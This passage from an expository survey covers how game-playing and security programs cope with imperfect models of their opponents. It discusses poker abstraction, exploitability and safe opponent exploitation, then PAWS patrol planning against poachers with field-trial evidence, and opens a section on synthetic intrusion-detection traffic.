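In every row except where the opponent has the full game, both players know only whether the shared card pairs their own. Letting both players distinguish queens from jacks made the resulting strategy more exploitable. Adding a pot-sized bet also raised exploitability in a no-limit version of Leduc, from 238.0 when both players could bet only all their chips to 373.3.

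A small game from the same paper shows the cause. The first player mixes two actions, A and B, and the second player has four. The numbers are the first player's winnings.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the best mixture plays B eight times in nine and guarantees 5.33. If the simulated opponent has only a and b, any mixture that plays B at least 62.5% of the time guarantees 7 in the simulation, and a learner could settle on any such mixture. These mixtures include the true optimum, and even the worst of them guarantees 3.75 in the full game. Adding c to the simulation makes B less attractive, because c holds B to 5, and the solution moves to playing B only 6 times in 11. The real opponent can respond with d, which punishes A and is still missing from the simulation. This holds the player to 3.27, less than any solution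 of the cruder model guarantees.

Giving the learner extra actions can also do harm. If the learner has only B and the opponent has only c, the learner wins 5, and B never wins less than 5 in the full game. If the learner also has A, it switches to A to win 8 against c, but A wins nothing if the opponent plays d in the full game.

Waugh and colleagues proved that modelling the player's side in more detail never makes the player more exploitable if the simulated opponent has every option of the real game. The last three rows of the table follow this rule. The player in the third row ignores its private card until the shared card appears, but trains against an unrestricted opponent. It is still less exploitable than a player who sees all three ranks and trains against an opponent with the same limits. The theorem was of little practical help for large games, because modelling even one unrestricted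 player usually took too much computation.

### How much strong programs could lose

In 2015 a program called Cepheus essentially solved limit hold'em without abstraction, using more than 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage. No-limit programs still relied on abstraction, and nobody could compute their exploitability. Researchers judged them by tournaments instead, in which the leading programs looked almost equal.

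*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) presents a way to get a lower bound that takes little computation. Its tester, local best response, queries the program under test for how it would act with each of the 1,326 possible private hands. It uses the responses to calculate how likely each hand is after every action. It then picks the action with the highest expected winnings, looking only one action ahead and assuming that neither player will bet again afterwards.

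The researchers tested four programs from the annual computer poker competition, including the second- and third-placed programs of 2016. They concluded with 97.5% confidence that each could lose more than 3.18 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). A player who folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds per hand on average. Less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three programs in the 2016 competition.

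Most of the losses came from grouping cards. The tester won 4,789 per hand against the University of Alberta's 2014 program using only bet sizes in that program's own abstraction, so mistranslated bets could not have caused the loss. Restricting the bet sizes was also a weakness. Lisý and Bowling tested another program that distinguished every hand but included only pot-sized and all-in bets. It could lose at most 90 per hand to an opponent confined to those bets, but it lost 2,403 per hand when the tester could choose from 56 options. A developer who evaluated the program only inside its own simulator would have missed the larger loss.

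### Libratus

In 2017 a program called Libratus became the first to beat top human players at two-player no-limit hold'em. Its designers, Brown and Sandholm, had it compute much of its strategy during the hand, as they describe in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017). Libratus started from a blueprint, which was a solution of a simplified version of the whole game. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains that it played the first half of each hand from a stored table, because its real-time solver always calculated to the end of the hand and was too slow to start earlier. In the second half, it repeatedly solved the rest of the hand in finer detail as play went on. When an opponent bet an amount missing from the blueprint, Libratus solved a new problem containing that exact bet instead of rounding it.

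Solving part of a poker hand is harder than solving a chess endgame because the answer depends on parts of the game that the players never reached. Suppose the blueprint predicts that the opponent makes a certain large bet only with strong hands. A program that relied fully on this prediction would always fold to the bet, and the opponent could then make it with weak hands. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual solution, which gives the simulated opponent the option of staying out of this part of the game. The new strategy must then let the opponent win no more than the blueprint would have, whichever hands the opponent brings into it.

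Brown and Sandholm reported the match in *Science* in 2018. Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals and won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Each night it selected bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any in its blueprint, then computed replies to add before the next day's play. The professionals' bets in effect revealed gaps in its model, and a gap they found one day might be gone the next. KataGo's adversaries had an easier task because they practised against a frozen copy.

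The match showed that a program built on a simplified game could beat experts who were actively looking for its gaps. It did not measure exploitability, and the near-ties between the competition programs are a reason not to infer exploitability from match results.

### Estimating an opponent from a few hands

Libratus repaired its own strategy and did not try to profit from the professionals' habits. An equilibrium strategy is safe against everyone, but it can win little from a bad player. Johanson and colleagues' near-equilibrium program beat a weak program, A60, by 93 millibets per hand, while a program computed specifically to beat A60 won by 2,170.

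To collect that money, a program has to use observed play to estimate how the opponent behaves, which is called opponent modelling. The evidence accumulates slowly. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, estimate that it takes around a thousand observations to confirm that an opponent who takes some action 28% of the time is deviating from an equilibrium rate of 10%, but 800 hands of Leduc supply only tens of observations for each type of situation. Many hands also end with a fold, so the program never sees which cards the opponent held.

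Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, made the most of little data by starting from the assumption that the opponent plays an equilibrium. Their program adds N imaginary observations of equilibrium play to the real ones:

estimated frequency = (N × equilibrium frequency + times observed) / (N + total observations).

If N = 10 and equilibrium players raise half the time in a given situation, the program estimates a raising rate of 40% for an opponent who raises in 3 of the first 10 hands, and 32% for one who has raised in 30 of 100. The program must also guess which hands the opponent raises with. One of its methods assumes that an opponent who raises too rarely raises with the same hands as an equilibrium player except the weakest, which is the most competent way to play that fits the data. This approach won significantly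 more than near-equilibrium play against several opponents in limit hold'em.

*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows that existing opponent-modelling methods are not guaranteed to approach the opponent's true strategy as they collect more data, even if the opponent never changes it.

### Hedging against a wrong model

Johanson and colleagues showed that a best response can fail badly even when the model is built from plenty of data. They observed each of seven programs, typically for 5 million hands, computed a best response to the resulting model, and played it against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium one. The table gives winnings in millibets per hand for four of the modelled opponents. They proposed the restricted response as a remedy.

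| Modelled opponent | Best response: against it | Best response: average over all eight | Restricted response: against it | Restricted response: average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |

The near-equilibrium program averaged 56 against the same eight opponents. Every best response computed against another program lost to A60, even though A60 is so weak that it loses more to the best response computed against it than it would by folding every hand.

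To compute a restricted Nash response, the program assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability m and otherwise plays freely. It solves this altered game just as it would solve poker. Setting m to 0 gives an equilibrium strategy, and setting it to 1 gives the best response to the model. For values in between, the opponent exploits the program's weaknesses when playing freely, so the solution keeps only weaknesses that win more than they lose overall. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability wins more against the model. For the table, they chose m for each opponent so that exploitability was about 100 millibets per hand.

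The guard from the first section faces the same trade-off. The safe mixture, which covers site A with probability 0.625, loses 3.75 to any attacker. At a higher probability p, the guard loses 9 − 8.4p to the modelled attacker, who strikes A nine times in ten, but loses 6p to an attacker who has watched the guard and strikes B. If the guard caps the worst loss at 4.2, p can rise to 0.7, and the loss to the modelled attacker drops to 3.12. The guard accepts 0.45 more exploitability in order to lose 0.63 less if the model is right.

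Each further increase in p adds 1.4 units of improvement per unit of added exploitability, until the guard is always at A. Because this rate is constant, a restricted response stays at the safe mixture while m is below 5/12 and jumps to always guarding A above it. To get p = 0.7, the guard has to set the cap directly. Poker has many more decisions at which to deviate, and some add far more profit than others for the same exploitability, so the first small deviations capture much of the profit. With a perfect model of one Leduc opponent who called too often, Li and Huang's restricted response at m = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability.

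A cruder compromise is to toss a coin before each hand and play either the best response or the equilibrium strategy. In the two-site game this is equivalent to choosing an intermediate p, but in poker it is much worse than the restricted response. With the same estimated models and m = 0.5, Li and Huang's coin-tossing strategy had an exploitability of 2.04 chips per hand, compared with about 0.15 for the restricted response, because it plays the unhedged best response half the time.

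Restricted responses also helped against unfamiliar opponents. Johanson and colleagues gave a program four restricted responses to choose from and let it shift towards whichever was winning. In 1,000-hand matches against two competition programs that had not been used to prepare it, it won more than the near-equilibrium program. A version that chose among four pure best responses did poorly against both opponents.

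### Trusting the model only where there is data

Using a single number m means trusting every part of the model equally. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that this fails when observations are limited. They modelled an overly aggressive program called Orange and assumed that it would call in any situation they had never observed. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising m made the response more exploitable and less profitable against the real Orange, because the response was learning to beat the assumed calls.

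Their data-biased response sets a separate probability for each decision point. One version uses

m = m_max × n / (s + n),

where n is how often the program has seen the opponent act at that point and s sets how much evidence it demands. With s = 1, a single observation gives half the maximum trust and nine give 90%. Where n is zero, the simulated opponent is entirely free, so the program prepares for the worst instead of inventing a habit. The formula also has a statistical justification. It gives the best worst-case result over a whole set of prior beliefs about the opponent, each worth no more than s observations.

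A variant whose trust in the data rose steadily over the first ten observations stayed close to equilibrium performance when it had only 100 hands to learn from, and it improved with more data. It could also learn from records of Orange playing itself, which were useless for the older method because they covered too few situations. A variant that gave full trust after a single observation still overfitted. These tests used records that revealed both players' cards after every hand, which does not happen in real matches.

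### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A cap on exploitability limits the loss in each round, but the loss can recur. The guard with p = 0.7 can lose an extra 0.45 on every strike for as long as the attacker keeps choosing B. Ganzfried and Sandholm explained in 2011 why risking only past winnings does not guarantee safety over the whole contest. A player who is ahead after 50 hands may have been lucky against a perfect opponent, and would then lose on average by deviating from equilibrium. They concluded that safe exploitation was impossible.

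Ganzfried and Sandholm's later paper, *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), overturned that conclusion by separating luck from the opponent's mistakes. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) summarises the rule as tracking the profit gained from those mistakes and risking at most that amount. The profit has to be an expected value, calculated from the probabilities with which the player chose its actions and not from how the cards fell.

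The two-site guard can't use this rule. Under the safe mixture, the guard loses an average of 3.75 whether the attacker strikes A or B, so the attacker can't make a mistake and the guard never gains anything to risk. If there is a third site, C, worth 1, the safe mixture still leaves it unguarded, because a strike there loses the guard only 1. An attacker who strikes C gives up 2.75, which becomes the guard's budget. Always guarding A risks an extra 2.25, which the budget covers. If the attacker then strikes B, the guard's total loss over the two strikes is 7, still less than the 7.5 it could lose on average in two rounds of safe play. The remaining budget is 0.5, and the guard must go back to cautious play.

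The rule requires the exact value of the game and an exact equilibrium strategy to fall back on, which are not available in large games. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, extended safe exploitation to programs that are only near equilibrium. Ge and colleagues instead proposed a different condition, adaptation safety, which requires only that the adapted strategy be no more exploitable than the blueprint, the strategy the program would otherwise have played. In their example, a rock-paper-scissors player has a blueprint that chooses paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against someone who always plays scissors, it loses 0.25 per game on average. Switching to rock half the time and the others a quarter each wins 0.25 and is exactly as exploitable as before. The condition is sensible when the blueprint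 is good, but with a blueprint like those Lisý and Bowling tested, an adapted strategy that could lose three big blinds a hand would still count as safe.

### Opponents who feign a style

An opponent may play badly on purpose, wait for the program to adapt, and then exploit the adaptation. Poker researchers call this "getting taught and exploited". It is a serious objection to opponent modelling because even a perfectly accurate record of past play does not protect against it.

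In the two-site game, an attacker can strike A nine times in ten without losing anything while the guard plays the safe mixture, because every strike earns 3.75 at either site. Once the guard moves to p = 0.7, keeping up the pretence earns only 3.12, but switching to B earns 4.2 until the guard notices. With the cap, each of those strikes on B earns 0.45 more than it would against the safe mixture, compared with 2.25 more if the guard had trusted the model completely. Under the 2015 rule, the trick cannot produce an overall gain, because a player risks only what the opponent has already lost through real mistakes.

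Li and Huang built a program around the cap and tested it against this kind of deception. The program keeps a confidence interval for how often the opponent takes each action in each type of situation. It treats a habit as real only when the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency, and then assumes the smallest deviation that the interval allows. It computes restricted responses for several values of m. Before using a response, it calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against that response, and rejects it if the amount exceeds the cap of 0.15 chips per hand. Because this check does not use the opponent model, a wrong or manipulated model can make the program miss opportunities but cannot push its expected loss above the cap.

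One test opponent in Leduc first played a strong, exploitable style and then switched to a best response. Over the match, the capped program lost 0.009 chips per hand, while the same program without the cap lost 1.25. Against an opponent that computed a new best response whenever the program changed strategy, the uncapped version lost 1.79 chips per hand, while the capped version's expected loss never exceeded 0.063 on any hand.

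Playing cautiously gives up much of the possible profit. Against 24 opponents with fixed flaws, the capped program was gaining 0.209 chips per hand over equilibrium play by the last fifth of each 800-hand match, about 18% of what a player with perfect knowledge would have gained. It exploited only 13 of the 24. When the flaws were slight deviations across many decisions, it confirmed a habit in 1 of 12 opponents after 800 hands and in 7 of 12 after 5,000.

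The exact check takes about three milliseconds in Leduc, but it requires going through the whole game. In full no-limit hold'em, a tester like Lisý and Bowling's can prove that a strategy is unsafe but not that it is safe. Like the safe mixture in the first section, a cap fails if the simulator's facts are wrong. If site B is worth 9 instead of 6, the guard at p = 0.7 can lose 6.3 instead of 4.2. This error does not arise in poker, because players know what is in the pot.

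### Learned adaptation in 2025 and 2026

Other recent programs learn how to adapt instead of solving a new game for each opponent. *StratFormer* (2026) uses a transformer to read the history of a match and choose the next action. It is trained first to model opponents, then to move from equilibrium play towards a best response, moving further against opponents with larger weaknesses. It gained against most of its test opponents and stayed close to equilibrium against an equilibrium player. But it learned how far to move from equilibrium from its training opponents, and unlike Li and Huang's program, it does not check each strategy before play. It may therefore be vulnerable to a deceptive opponent unlike any in training.

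*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* addresses another problem in large games, where a program can look only a few moves ahead and has to estimate what happens afterwards. Earlier methods could not use the opponent model in that estimate, so a habit the opponent shows only late in the hand would not affect the program's early decisions.

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) limits the program's total deviation from a safe strategy over the whole match. Before each deviation, the program takes into account how much a strong opponent could win from it and how much the program might gain by saving that part of its allowance for later. The second consideration matters most when the opponent's style shifts, because a program that uses its whole allowance on an early, minor weakness can't deviate to exploit a larger one.

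## Ranger patrols planned from a model of poachers

A poker program has a record of every bet its opponent makes, but park rangers rarely see poachers and know about them mainly from the wire snares they leave. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that rangers remove only about 10% of snares. Patrol planners have to predict poachers' behaviour from this small and uneven sample.

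The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) uses past patrol records to predict poaching. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes its three parts: the predictive model, a game-theoretic planner that divides patrol effort across the park, and a route planner that accounts for terrain.

### Committing to a plan first

Researchers usually treat patrolling as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. In *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015), the defender has far fewer patrols than targets and chooses the probability of covering each one. The attacker then picks a target, knowing these probabilities but not where the patrols are that day. The guard from the first section plays the smallest game of this kind, covering site A (worth 10) with probability p and site B (worth 6) otherwise.

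Real parks restrict which probabilities of patrolling each area are possible. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) divides three parks into one-square-kilometre cells, about 2,500 to 4,600 per park. Every patrol must start and end at a patrol post and needs time to cross each cell, so covering a remote cell also takes patrol time in the cells along the way. The planner earns one point for each attack that rangers detect.

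### Records that follow the patrols

Rangers record snares only where they go, and they miss many even there. If poachers are active in a cell with probability r in a given month, and each of n visits has a chance d of finding the evidence, then

chance of a recorded find = r × [1 − (1 − d)ⁿ].

Suppose poachers set snares in each of two cells in half of all months, and a visit in those months has a 10% chance of finding them. Rangers who visit the first cell once a month will record poaching there in 5% of months. If they visit the second ten times a month, they will record it there in 33%. A learner that treats these records as the true rates of poaching will estimate more than six times as much poaching in the second cell and send even more patrols there, which will produce more records.

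Rangers who record no poaching in a cell of the map may not have searched it hard enough, whereas a find proves that poaching took place. PAWS therefore trains several models on the same finds but different sets of blank records. Each model ignores blanks from cells where rangers walked less than a minimum distance, which rises from one model to the next. Xu, Gholami and colleagues report that this raised the area under the curve by 0.100 on average. This score is the probability that the model ranks a random cell with a recorded find above a random cell without one, so guessing scores 0.5. However, the test data come from the same patrols, so the score has some of the same bias.

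Older records are of limited use because staffing, land use and the price of illegal wildlife products change, and poachers change their behaviour with them. Some parks have up to 20 years of data, but *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses at most the latest three years for training. Pooling data from several parks doesn't make up for the shortage of usable data either, because poaching patterns and landscapes differ too much between parks.

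### Modelling how poachers choose

With so few data, researchers assumed a general rule for how people choose targets and estimated only a few numbers from the records. PAWS began in 2014 with subjective utility quantal response, in which

chance of attacking a site ∝ exp(w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty).

Coverage is the probability that a patrol protects the site, reward is what the attacker gains from a successful strike, and penalty is what the attacker loses from a failed one. The planner divides each site's result by the total over all sites to get the probability that the attacker chooses that site. An attacker who follows this rule usually prefers better targets but sometimes picks a poor one. If all the weights are zero, the attacker chooses at random, and as the weights grow in proportion to one another, the attacker's choice approaches a best response.

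The weights can completely change the plan. In the two-site game, take w₂ = 0.5 and suppose the penalty is the same at both sites, so that it cancels out. The probability of a strike on A is then

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−[w₁(2p − 1) + 2])).

Putting this into the guard's expected loss gives the following plans.

| Assumed coverage weight w₁ | Best p | Predicted loss | Loss if the true weight is −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
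| 0 (ignores patrols) | 1 | 0.72 | 5.99 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 2.76 | 5.21 |
| −8 | 0.64 | 3.73 | 3.73 |

If planners underestimate how much attackers avoid patrols, they get a plan that they confidently expect to work but that fails badly. Overestimating it does less harm. The plan made for a weight of −8 loses 3.65 if the true weight is −2, while the best possible plan would lose 2.76.

Experiments with people have produced both negative and positive values for this weight. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) uses a value of −8.23 from earlier human-subject games. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes experiments in which every fitted weight was positive, as though guards attracted attackers, even though participants had avoided the most heavily guarded targets and attacked those with moderate to very low coverage.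 With w₁ = +2, our guard would always stay at A and expect to lose only 0.11. To correct the model, the researchers added a curve that converts the true coverage into the coverage people seem to perceive.

Other models assume different kinds of error. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) names prospect theory, in which people misjudge probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains, and anchoring, in which they think coverage is more even than it is. A defender can also train the attacker model to produce a better defence instead of more accurate predictions. In the human-subject games, this "game-focused" training beat the usual method by up to 33%, but not in the eight-target games when it had fewer than ten games to train on.

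PAWS later moved to decision trees and other statistical models, which make fewer assumptions about how poachers reason. More complex models have brought only modest gains. Kong and colleagues found that a simple linear model was often competitive with neural networks, and they attribute this to small, noisy datasets. At Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, their own generative model had an average area under the precision–recall curve of 0.411, compared with 0.384 for the best alternative and 0.367 for the linear model. Planners therefore still have to choose patrols without knowing which of several models is right.

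### Planning for the worst plausible model

Worst-case planning starts from a set of models that the defender considers plausible. A maximin plan has the highest guaranteed value:

maximin: max over policies π of min over models m of V(π, m).

Suppose the guard thinks the attacker strikes A either nine times in ten or two times in ten. The expected loss is 9 − 8.4p in the first case and 2 + 2.8p in the second. Raising p lowers the first loss and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. They are equal at p = 0.625, the safe mixture from the first section, where the loss is 3.75.

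Minimax regret instead compares each result with the best that was possible under the same model:

minimax regret: min over π of max over m of [V*(m) − V(π, m)],

where V*(m) is the value of the best policy for model m. If q = 0.9, the best policy always guards A and loses 0.6, so the regret is 8.4(1 − p). If q = 0.2, the best policy always guards B and loses 2, so the regret is 2.8p. These are equal at p = 0.75, where the regret is 2.1.

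| Guard's policy | Loss if q = 0.9 | Loss if q = 0.2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.6 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| p = 0.75 (minimax regret) | 2.7 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| p = 0.625 (maximin) | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.15 |
| Always B | 9 | 2 | 8.4 |

Xu, Perrault and colleagues prefer regret because it is less conservative than maximin and less sensitive to the worst outcomes. For example, suppose the guard also thinks that a gang might overrun both sites, causing a loss of 9 if the guard is at B and 9.1 if the guard is at A. The maximin plan is now to guard B every time, because any other choice risks losing slightly more than 9. This reduces the loss from the gang by at most 0.1, but gives up 8.4 against the attacker who prefers A. The minimax-regret plan stays at p = 0.75, because the guard's choice makes almost no difference if the gang comes.

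Neither method protects against an attacker outside the set. Both values of q describe attackers with fixed habits. If p = 0.75, an attacker who watches the guard can strike B and cause an average loss of 4.5, compared with 3.75 under the maximin plan. If the defender is worried about surveillance, the set has to include models of how attackers respond to patrols.

### How planner and nature take turns

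A park has too many possible patrol plans and poacher models to compare them all. The double-oracle method treats the problem as a game between a planner, who wants low regret, and an imaginary opponent called nature, who chooses the poacher model that makes regret high. The method starts with a few plans and models, then adds only each player's best responses to the other. A procedure that finds a best response is called an "oracle".

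In the guard example, with q anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, the method works like this:

1. Start with one model, q = 0.9. The planner's best response is always to guard A.
2. Nature looks for the model that makes this plan most regrettable and finds q = 0.2, where the regret is 2.8. The best plan for that model is always to guard B.
3. Solve the small game with these two plans and two models. The planner guards A three times in four, and nature chooses q = 0.9 one time in four. The expected regret is 2.1.
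4. Look for a new plan or model that would improve either side's result. There is none, so the method stops.

In larger problems, steps 2 to 4 repeat, with each side responding to the other's current mixture. The section on Go describes a method that extends this idea to train populations of game-playing programs.

Xu, Perrault and colleagues used reinforcement learning for both oracles in an algorithm called MIRROR. Nature's task is harder because changing the poacher model also changes the best patrol policy, which the algorithm needs to calculate regret. MIRROR therefore trains an alternative patrol policy together with the model, sometimes updating either one alone and sometimes both. Because learned best responses are imperfect, it also slightly alters nature's models, trains a policy for each altered version and adds those policies to the planner's list. The researchers stopped after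 ten rounds to limit computing time.

They tested MIRROR in a simulator based on records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. Each cell of the park has an attractiveness to poachers, which the planner knows only within a range. The probability of an attack also falls with last month's patrols in that cell and rises with last month's patrols in neighbouring cells. Snares reduce wildlife unless rangers are there to stop them, and the planner's reward is the amount of wildlife left at the end. In the default setting, going from the bottom to the top of the attractiveness range multiplied the odds of an attack by about 20, enough to raise a 10% chance to 69%.

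MIRROR had lower maximum regret in every setting than the methods it was compared with, which included a plan that assumed the middle of each range, a maximin method and another regret-based method. Its advantage grew when patrols had to be planned further ahead. Planning for up to 100 cells took several hours of computing, which is practical for rangers who plan once a month.

The comparison scored methods on the quantity that MIRROR minimises, so MIRROR would be expected to beat a maximin method. More importantly, the models in a given test differed only in where poachers want to go. They all assumed the same strength of response to patrols, although the two-site example shows how much depends on that number. The simulator's default deterrence coefficient was −5, while the researchers' estimates from the park's records ranged from −0.04 to −0.31. The scales for patrol effort may differ,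 so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the simulated poachers may have been much easier to deter than real ones.

### How much caution is too much

A robust plan performs worse than one built on the defender's best guess whenever that guess is right. If the attacker strikes A nine times in ten, the minimax-regret guard loses 2.7 instead of 0.6. Rangers with few patrols may reasonably object to losing that much to guard against behaviour that poachers may not show.

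The loss depends on which models the defender treats as plausible, and small changes to that set can matter a lot. If the lowest plausible q is 0.3 instead of 0.2, the minimax-regret guard covers A with probability 0.875. If it is 0.1, the probability falls to 0.66. If the set includes every q from 0 to 1, minimax regret gives the same answer as maximin, p = 0.625, and the defender's data do not affect the plan.

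*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) offers a way to adjust this. It trains a generative model on past poaching and considers every pattern of behaviour within a certain statistical distance of the model. For any patrol plan, the worst of these patterns multiplies the learned probability of each attack by exp(−γ × the defender's value), so more damaging attacks become more likely. A larger γ allows patterns further from the learned model. Suppose our guard always stays at A and the learned model has q = 0.9. The defender then loses nothing from a strike on A and 6 from a strike on B. The worst pattern has q = 0.83 when γ = 0.1 and q = 0.31 when γ = 0.5. In the second case, guarding B would be better.

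On synthetic data and records from Murchison Falls, the robust plans had 62% to 74% less average regret than plans made by assuming the same generative model was exactly right. This is the best evidence that the robust plans aren't too cautious, because average regret measures ordinary performance as well as disasters. Results got worse when γ was close to zero and also when it was too large, since the worst case could then be behaviour so unlike the data that the model was no longer informative. The researchers chose γ by testing plans on records they had set aside, which is a sensible way to measure ordinary prediction error, but old records can't show how poachers would respond to a new patrol plan.

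PAWS is cautious in another way, which may make the data problem worse. Its planner lowers the value of a cell when the prediction there is uncertain, so it sends fewer patrols to places with little data. Those places then stay unfamiliar, and poachers could move into them. Xu, Gholami and colleagues note that the same uncertainty estimates could instead direct rangers to these places to improve the records. They also report that accounting for uncertainty increased snare detection by an average of 30%, but they calculated this figure rather than measuring it in the field. The calculation compares the cautious and ordinary plans by the uncertainty-adjusted score that the cautious plan was chosen to maximise, so the cautious plan was bound to do at least as well.

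### Field tests in Uganda and Cambodia

The first PAWS trial sent rangers in Queen Elizabeth National Park to two rarely patrolled areas where the model predicted a high risk of poaching. They found more poaching than the historical average, but the trial had no comparison area, and Xu, Gholami and colleagues call it inconclusive. A later test in the same park covered 27 areas with high or low predicted risk. It gave better evidence that the model can predict poaching, although only 9% of the area tested was high-risk.

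Xu, Gholami and colleagues designed stronger tests for Murchison Falls and for Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They selected high-, medium- and low-risk areas that rangers had seldom patrolled, and did not tell the rangers the risk level of each area. The table combines the two Murchison Falls trials, from November 2017 to March 2018, and shows the first Srepok trial, from December 2018 to January 2019. The last column is calculated from their totals.

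| Park and predicted risk | Cells patrolled | Cells with poaching | Distance patrolled | Cells with poaching per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, high | 54 | 23 (43%) | 269 km | 8.6 |
| Murchison Falls, medium | 55 | 12 (22%) | 115 km | 10.4 |
| Murchison Falls, low | 23 | 3 (13%) | 58 km | 5.2 |
| Srepok, high | 42 | 14 (33%) | 104 km | 13.5 |
| Srepok, medium | 40 | 5 (13%) | 111 km | 4.5 |
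| Srepok, low | 36 | 0 | 84 km | 0 |

The Murchison Falls result is weaker than it first appears. Rangers found poaching in a much larger share of the high-risk cells, but they also walked about 5 km in each one, and just over 2 km in each medium-risk cell. Per kilometre walked, they found slightly less poaching in the high-risk group than in the medium-risk one. This measure is somewhat biased against the high-risk group, because it counts a cell only once however many snares the cell contains. Still, the extra searching probably explains part of the difference in the share of cells where rangers found poaching.

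The evidence from Srepok is much better. Rangers put similar effort into all three risk groups and found clearly more poaching where the model predicted higher risk. The second trial there had a similar result, with poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk cells, 2 of 25 medium-risk cells and none of the low-risk ones.

Rangers also removed more than 1,000 snares from Srepok in the first month, compared with the usual two or three hundred. It is unclear how much of the increase was due to PAWS. The park had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016, and Xu, Gholami and colleagues warn against comparisons with historical averages. Rangers found poaching in 32 cells that month, but in only 19 cells in the test areas over two months, so some of the snares probably came from elsewhere in the park.

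None of these trials compared PAWS with patrols that rangers planned themselves. The extra effort at Murchison Falls suggests that rangers already had a good idea of where the risk was, so the model's contribution may be smaller than the gap between high- and low-risk cells.

### What the trials can show about deterrence

The field tests measured whether PAWS could predict where rangers would find poaching, not whether patrols later reduced it. Rangers could find a large number of snares because they searched better or because there were more poachers.

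The evidence on deterrence comes from Xu, Perrault and colleagues' analysis of seven years of patrols in Queen Elizabeth National Park. They estimate that one extra unit of patrol effort in a cell, on a normalised scale, reduced the odds of a find there the next month by about 15%. More patrolling in neighbouring cells was followed by more finds in the cell, which suggests that some poachers moved instead of giving up.

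There are other possible explanations. Rangers remove the snares they find, which leaves fewer for the next patrol even if no poacher has changed plans. Poachers and rangers may also both follow animals across several cells, which would make it look as though patrols had displaced the poaching. A convincing test would assign high and low patrol levels at random, then search those cells and their neighbours with equal effort.

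### Deployment in 2025 and 2026

PAWS reached rangers through SMART, the software that many parks use to record patrols. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) reported that the developers had built PAWS into the next SMART update. A test version appeared in SMART 7. SMART's website describes a field visit to a reserve in Belize, where the team faced illegal logging and hunting with guns, whereas earlier tests had mainly concerned snares.

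The wide use of SMART is not evidence that PAWS is widely used. In August 2025, Kong and colleagues were still planning field pilots of their new prediction model in Murchison Falls and Nigeria's Cross River National Park, and intended to add it to SMART only if the results were conclusive. Their design corrects the main weakness of the earlier Murchison Falls test by keeping patrol effort similar across risk groups and counting snares per kilometre. They also plan to compare the model's guidance with rangers' intuition. The Srepok trials appear to be the latest published field tests of PAWS with comparison areas.

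About 1,200 sites use SMART, but its developers will gradually replace it with SERCA, which combines SMART with the rival platform EarthRanger (Mongabay, *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership*, 2026). They expected to begin the rollout by the end of 2026. It is unclear whether SERCA will include predictive patrol planning.

A simpler method has produced a large improvement in Malaysia. *Catching needles in haystacks* (Pickles, 2026) describes a decade of patrols in 1,200 square kilometres of mountainous forest. The planners mapped routes according to how poachers use the terrain and tracked how long it had been since rangers last patrolled each one. Detection of active incursions rose from 16% to 50% with the same number of patrol teams. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed, but the detection rate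 is closer to what rangers want than a prediction score is. Tracking neglected routes also sends rangers back to places where recent records are missing.

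## Intrusion detectors trained on synthetic network traffic

Intrusion detectors are programs that watch a network and raise an alarm at signs of an attack. A company can record millions of network connections a day, but it can rarely share the records, because they contain private messages and passwords, and it usually doesn't know which connections were attacks. Researchers who build intrusion detectors have therefore relied on synthetic traffic since the late 1990s.

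Many of these detectors are classifiers, which learn from a fixed set of labelled examples to sort new connections into normal and malicious. A classifier takes no actions during training, so the simulator needs to run only once, and other researchers can reuse its recorded output for years. Any artefact of the simulator stays in that dataset, and a classifier can learn it as easily as a real sign of an attack.

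### A simulated air force base

In 1998 MIT's Lincoln Laboratory began comparing intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency. In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, Lippmann, Fried and colleagues (2000) explain why they did not use real traffic. Staging attacks on a working network would have exposed private information and could have damaged systems. Removing the private information from recorded traffic would have meant examining every email, file transfer and web visit, and inserting attacks afterwards without leaving artefacts would have been hard.

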